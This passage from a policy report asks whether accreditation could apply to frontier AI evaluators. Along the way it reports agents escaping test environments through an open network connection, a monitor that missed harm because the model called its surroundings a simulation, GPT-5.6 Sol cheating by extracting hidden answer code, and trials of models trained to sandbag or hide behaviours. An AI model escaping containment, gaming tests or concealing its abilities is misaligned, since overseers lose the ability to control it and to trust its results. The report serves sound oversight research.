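Accreditation would not automatically make such reports public. An accreditor usually keeps what it learns confidential, so it would need permission to warn other organisations about a shared fault, even without naming the company.

### Would a visit have caught the problems?

An assessor who only read records at Irregular would almost certainly have found nothing. In its first search, Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006. A random sample of 100 runs would have had about a 1 in 235 chance of including any of the six. Irregular says the trouble usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps.

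Testing the connection would have been far more productive, because the break-ins were rare but the connection was presumably open every time anyone ran an affected scenario. An assessor who picked one of those scenarios and tried to reach an outside website could have found the fault in minutes.

An assessor might also have missed the fault. Four developers with large security teams relied on Irregular, and none of them noticed it before July. Audits in Northern Ireland overlooked a faulty bacteria counter, and an assessor's visit could have failed in the same way. But an assessor's whole job would have been to study the environment, while the developers were busy studying their models. One good visit could also have protected all four developers, which makes a shared testing firm an efficient place to send an assessor.

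Timing matters more for OpenAI, because 46 days passed between the first clear warning and the break-in at Hugging Face. One visit a year on a random date would have had about a one-in-eight chance of falling in that period. Even then, the assessor would have needed to see the right alert and understand it better than OpenAI's own responders did.

A visit before the warnings could still have been useful if it had included a drill. An assessor could have invented an alert like the one on 27 June and asked the staff on call what they would do. If they had said the run could continue, the assessor could have required a clearer rule before a real alert came.

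Assessors would also have to test the monitoring, because a company whose monitor misses serious incidents could still truthfully say that it reviews every run. Anthropic ran its new monitors on the records of its incidents. The monitors that work live reliably caught the behaviour, but the ones that review written reasoning afterwards missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. The model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, so the monitor treated the harm as unreal.

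### What the companies changed

| Change | Who made or promised it | Could an accreditor have required it earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking before every test that the environment is closed | Anthropic, for itself and its outside testers | Yes |
| Confirming that each task has a solution | Anthropic, for itself and its outside testers | Yes, as part of validating the method |
| Live monitoring that alerts staff | Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, if assessors also tested it |
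| Clear rules on who can stop a run or restart it | OpenAI | Yes |
| A clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with the customer | Irregular | Yes |
| Pausing some training | Anthropic and OpenAI | Not normally, though it could suspend accreditation |
| Moving staff to safety and security work | OpenAI after the incident; Anthropic from April, before it knew of any | Only indirectly, by requiring enough resources |

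An accreditor could have required most of the practical measures, and several of them are cheap. For example, OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. An assessor could test that rule by timing how staff respond.

Accreditors don't usually have the power to order the most expensive measures the companies took. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold while it checked its safeguards. Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Accreditors normally decide whether an organisation is competent, not whether it should be training a particular model. They can withdraw their approval, but that would stop the training only if a law, an insurer or a major customer required the approval.

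The companies also moved faster than any standards committee could. Anthropic had written rules for its outside testers and resumed external tests within about five weeks of disclosing the incidents. But these changes came after the damage, when legislators and reporters were watching, and a company that writes its own rules can relax them later. An accreditor's surveillance visit a year later is a fairly good way to check whether it has.

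An accreditor might also have got answers that legislators did not. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta with concerns that included how it authorises weaker safeguards during tests. Representative Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic asking who was responsible for reviewing the test environments' network logs, and complained that the company had not answered when he first asked. An assessor can refuse to approve a laboratory until it answers that question, although the public may never see the answer.

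Finding out why a model behaved as it did is different from accreditation. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records and interview staff. Anthropic agreed to give METR broad access for at least eight weeks, and by October METR's researchers had employee-level access to its internal systems, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. Few accreditation visits involve that much access.

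Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with stronger controls. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own for now, but may not in the future. A standard based on the flaws of 2026 would therefore need frequent revision, and assessors would need to repeat escape attempts with each new generation of models.

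Anthropic's rules for outside testers already work somewhat like a private accreditation scheme, in which the customer sets the conditions and can switch to another tester. If every developer writes its own rules, Irregular could face four sets for the same environment. The developers could instead agree on one set and pay one assessor to check the environment against it, preferably by trying to break out of the environment.

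## Can frontier AI evaluation meet the demands made of an accredited laboratory?

AI evaluators can already keep good records and report their doubts honestly, as an accredited laboratory must. They have more trouble showing that their tests measure the right thing, that another team would get the same result, and that the result still holds when somebody relies on it. In one 2026 evaluation, the main figure changed more than twentyfold depending on how the team scored cheating. An accreditor could therefore check today whether a team works carefully, but could rarely confirm that its results mean what a buyer would assume.

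### Do the tests measure the right thing?

Coding tests should be among the easiest AI tests to validate, because a computer can check whether a program works. Yet SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers have widely used to compare models, turned out to have many faults. For each problem, the model reads a description of a bug in real software and writes a fix. It passes if the fixed software passes automatic tests that the model can't see. OpenAI made a serious attempt to validate the set before releasing it in 2024, having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

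OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault was a test that rejected correct repairs. One test, for instance, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

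About 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the full set. The other 362 problems probably contain fewer impossible ones, since models usually solved them, but the audit did not check whether their tests were too lenient.

OpenAI also found that its GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recall some of the problems or their official fixes from training. The faulty tests therefore lowered models' scores while the remembered answers raised them, both by unknown amounts.

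OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that set too, and an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

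The top score of 80.3% should itself have raised suspicion, because it means a model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken tasks. Some of the tests were so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had also copied answers from the projects' own histories, and that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason.

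An accredited laboratory must have a procedure for handling complaints. In the forum thread *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider who had noticed the problem earlier describes auditing the whole set, finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and reporting this to the maintainers, who did not reply.

An accreditor could reasonably require evaluators to check a small random sample of a benchmark's tasks, though not to produce a perfect test. If engineers had examined 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, they could have estimated the share of broken ones to within about nine percentage points. The sample would need to include tasks that models pass, because an evaluator who examines only the failures would miss tests that are too easy.

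Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to validate than tests of coding. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, gives two examples. A hacking contest may measure skill at puzzles instead of the ability to attack a real network, and a biology exam may measure general knowledge instead of the ability to make a weapon. Nobody can responsibly validate the biology exam by building a weapon.

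### How uncertain is the result?

METR summarises a model's ability with a "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the method uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

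| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model's measured horizon depends heavily on how evaluators score cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 50 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeded on 30% of the tasks, so its horizon is shorter than 50 hours. If evaluators exclude the four cheated attempts, it succeeded on three out of six, so its horizon is exactly 50 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeded on 70%, so its horizon is longer than 50 hours.

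When METR excluded attempts that involved cheating, it lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two days' work to more than five years', which is too wide to be very useful.

An accredited laboratory has to follow its written method, so it could have reported 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, and stated that it counted cheating as failure. That would be defensible, much as a school gives no marks for a copied exam. But the interval allows only for chance, not for the choice of scoring rule, and a reader could easily mistake it for the full uncertainty. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different figure with different instructions.

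An accredited laboratory could not have reported 270 hours as a measurement, because METR says that figure is well beyond the range in which its tasks are reliable. When a result exceeds its instrument's reliable range, a laboratory can say only that the true value is probably high.

METR disclosed that the tasks had failed to measure this model. It published all three results and called none of them robust, which is close to what accreditation requires. An accreditor should count this as good work.

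METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory give opinions if it labels them as opinions and identifies any data that came from the customer. METR made the basis of its conclusion clear, so the conclusion would probably meet these requirements.

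METR's contract with OpenAI could be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. For that reason, METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Could another team get the same result?

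Two teams can test the same model and get different scores because they gave it different tools, instructions or computing resources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says results may depend substantially on such choices and describes AI auditing as still immature.

An evaluator can check its set-up by reproducing another team's result. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, did this before comparing models on SWE-Bench Pro. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports reproducing the score that OpenAI had published for GPT-5.4, and finding and fixing several faults in the software that ran the tests. This was careful work, but two teams can get the same score and both be misled if the tasks are broken.

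The Frontier Model Forum lists several obstacles to repeating a test. Models don't always give the same answer twice, the original instructions may contain company secrets, and the second team needs a nearly identical version of the model. A water laboratory can keep part of a sample in case somebody disputes the result, but an AI evaluator usually can't keep a copy of the model, because it stays on the developer's computers. Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers to maintain access to the version the evaluators tested, even after a newer one replaces it.

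Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to make tests of generative AI more consistent. It covers benchmarking, which scores a system against criteria set in advance, and red teaming, in which testers improvise attacks to find weaknesses. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says the standard would make results easier to reproduce and compare. The summary in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* says the standard would also cover how to analyse, interpret and document results.

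The proposal describes what a good test should achieve but does not set quantities, such as a minimum number of prompts. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000. A tester who sends 50 prompts has about a 5% chance of seeing a dangerous answer, while one who sends 5,000 has a more than 99% chance. Both could conform to the standard and reach opposite conclusions. The standard would still help if it required them to report how many prompts they sent, because a reader could then see why they disagreed.

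The proposal also covers only systems that take in text and produce text, and only attacks made through prompts, so it leaves out tampering with the training data. It does not mention agents that use software tools, such as the ones that escaped from their tests in 2026.

The vote on whether to start the project closed on 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a listing by the Serbian standards body, ISS. A year later, ISO still listed it as a newly registered project with a working group's draft. ISO plans to publish it as a Technical Specification, which it uses for subjects still under development.

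### Could evaluators sit proficiency tests?

*Proficiency Testing Providers*, from South Korea's accreditation body, KOLAS, describes one kind of proficiency test that uses reference materials with known properties. For AI evaluators, the reference material could be a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave in a particular way.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. They had an automated investigator question each model and make ten guesses about what was wrong with it. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool. Success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

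A proficiency test would need stricter marking than that. The investigator lost no marks for nine wrong guesses, and never had to identify a harmless model because every model had something wrong with it. The organiser would also need new models, because Sheshadri and colleagues have published theirs and applicants could practise on them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a blinded trial, led by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which a team of evaluators tried to identify which of five models were concealing their abilities during tests. The team judged one of the five correctly in the first round and two in a second round with more techniques available, about as well as random guessing would do. In the first round it wrongly suspected all three harmless models, a mistake that could delay a safe product or teach a developer to ignore warnings.

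Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and a handful of models cannot give a reliable success rate. They also trained the models to mislead the evaluators, which may have made the task harder than finding a problem that arises by accident. Even so, the result shows why an accreditor would find it hard to set a pass mark. In chemistry, the test organiser knows roughly how accurate competent laboratories are. If a well-qualified AI team does no better than chance, a buyer learns more from a failed test about the state of the methods than about the team.

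A fair test would also take a long time. An organiser would need to give each team about 39 models to distinguish a team that judges 80% of them correctly from one that judges 50% correctly. The evaluators in the British trial had 160 person-hours for five models in the first round. At that rate, 39 models would take one person more than seven months. Teams could spread the work over several years, as laboratories do, but the methods would change meanwhile.

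No accreditation body appears to run such a scheme yet. Until one does, evaluators could compare their results on the same publicly available model, which would at least show whose results differed from the rest. Accreditation bodies already recognise such comparisons, which ILAC (2024) covers in the same policy as proficiency tests. A network of government AI institutes held joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, so some teams have practice at this.

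### How long does a result stay true?

Singapore accredits its AI testers for 12 months. In February 2026 OpenAI was checking whether GPT-5.2 had memorised test answers. By June METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, and by September outside evaluators had tested Astra. A team accredited in February would still have been accredited in September, although each model might have needed different tests.

A year is a reasonable period for some purposes, since a team that keeps careful records in February will probably still do so in December. Its methods may become outdated sooner, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities exceeded what METR's tasks could measure. An accreditor could state the range in which a method works, as it would for a measuring instrument, and ask for new evidence when a model exceeds that range.

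The result of a single evaluation can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can change the risk without changing the model, by giving it a new tool, relaxing a filter or rewriting its standing instructions. They propose a "live certification" that lapses or drops to a lower grade when an important condition changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review each major training run, release or incident when it happened, and monitor the model's behaviour continuously. The proposal makes sense, but nobody has agreed on which changes are large enough to count. If every small update cancelled the certificate, developers would spend much of the year without one.

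Results may also fail to carry over from the test to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings tested. One reason is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Britain's AI Security Institute says in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that this possibility complicates its findings. But the institute also found that models could barely tell records of its tests from records of real use, so a realistic test may reduce the problem. Mallen also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models are not pursuing long-term goals of their own when they cheat on tasks.

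*Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that governments now ask about, and that evaluators should also use evidence from the model's internal workings. Such evidence would be valuable if the methods for obtaining it were reliable. So far these methods are not clearly better than behavioural tests, since the investigator in AuditBench did best with tools that used only the model's inputs and outputs.

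### How much trust does an audit require?

No audit can check everything, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much the auditor saw and how much the reader must still take on trust. The costs below are their own very uncertain estimates, and the dates are their predictions from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | What the reader still has to trust | Time and cost | When feasible |
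|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system through the developer's interface, plus a little internal information | Most of what the company says | A few weeks or more; $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | Some of the model's internal workings, internal documents, samples of logs, and staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
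| 3, high | Everything inside the models, with continuous monitoring and the right to examine any area | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Years; several million dollars annually | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4, very high | All of that, plus the hardware, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections by separate teams | That nobody has compromised the hardware supply or invented a completely new way to cheat | Continuous; several million dollars annually | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

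At level 1, an auditor might say that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but could not say whether the company had a more dangerous model in another building. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol resembles level 1, while SecureBio's four days with Astra fall short of it. METR's later access to Anthropic's internal systems comes closer to level 2.

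Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as an early goal for the leading companies. They consider level 3 very difficult at best today and level 4 infeasible.

The hardest problem is knowing that a company has disclosed everything. An auditor may read every document the company supplies and never learn about a training run it left out. Small actions can also have large effects, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying a model out of a data centre on a memory stick. One remedy is to account for all of a company's computing power, so that a large secret training run would leave a gap in the figures. Another is to pay rewards to staff who report omissions.

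Secrecy makes this harder, because the records that would reassure an outsider are often the ones a competitor or foreign government would most like to steal. Cryptography may eventually let a company prove a fact about a model without revealing the model. Trials of secure testing have worked, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

Finally, the auditor has to keep checking after the first examination, since a company could meet every condition and change a setting the next day. That requires automatic monitoring that the company cannot secretly alter.

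The levels would make reports much easier to compare and would discourage a company from presenting a three-week test as proof that it is safe. But they describe the audit rather than the auditor's skill, so a weak team with complete access could still miss a danger. Brundage and colleagues say accredited organisations should carry out audits from level 2 upwards, so somebody has to start accrediting them.

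### Accredit now, or wait for better methods?

The best argument for waiting is that an accreditor could make everyone use a bad test. If an accreditor had written OpenAI's February 2026 advice into its criteria, evaluators would have had to use SWE-Bench Pro, even though nearly a third of its tasks were broken, until a committee revised the rules. A required test also gives developers a reason to train their models to pass it. Brundage and colleagues support accreditation but also warn that standardisation "should not lock in immature practices".

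The Frontier Model Forum treats standards as a longer-term project and wants the science and practice of evaluation to advance alongside them. This position is reasonable, but the Forum's members are developers, who keep more control over who evaluates them while no standard exists.

Waiting for better methods also has drawbacks. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency in the field is "quite poor", and evaluators said that no standards govern what their reports include. A buyer with two reports has little basis for preferring one. Regulators in Illinois and California also face deadlines in 2028, so they will have to decide who is competent whether or not the methods have improved.

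The two sides disagree less if accreditation covers how a team works and leaves the choice of tests open. An accreditor could require every team to check a sample of its test items, state its scoring rules before it sees the results, report all the uncertainty it knows about and keep records that let others repeat the work. None of those requirements would have gone out of date in 2026. Accreditation bodies already offer some laboratories a "flexible scope", which lets them adopt new methods within an agreed field without waiting for a new assessment.

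Buyers could read too much into the certificate. The British trial suggests that a team could meet all these requirements and still be unable to find a hidden behaviour. The accreditor could reduce that risk by publishing each team's results on models with planted behaviours, including false alarms, even if it is too early to set a pass mark.
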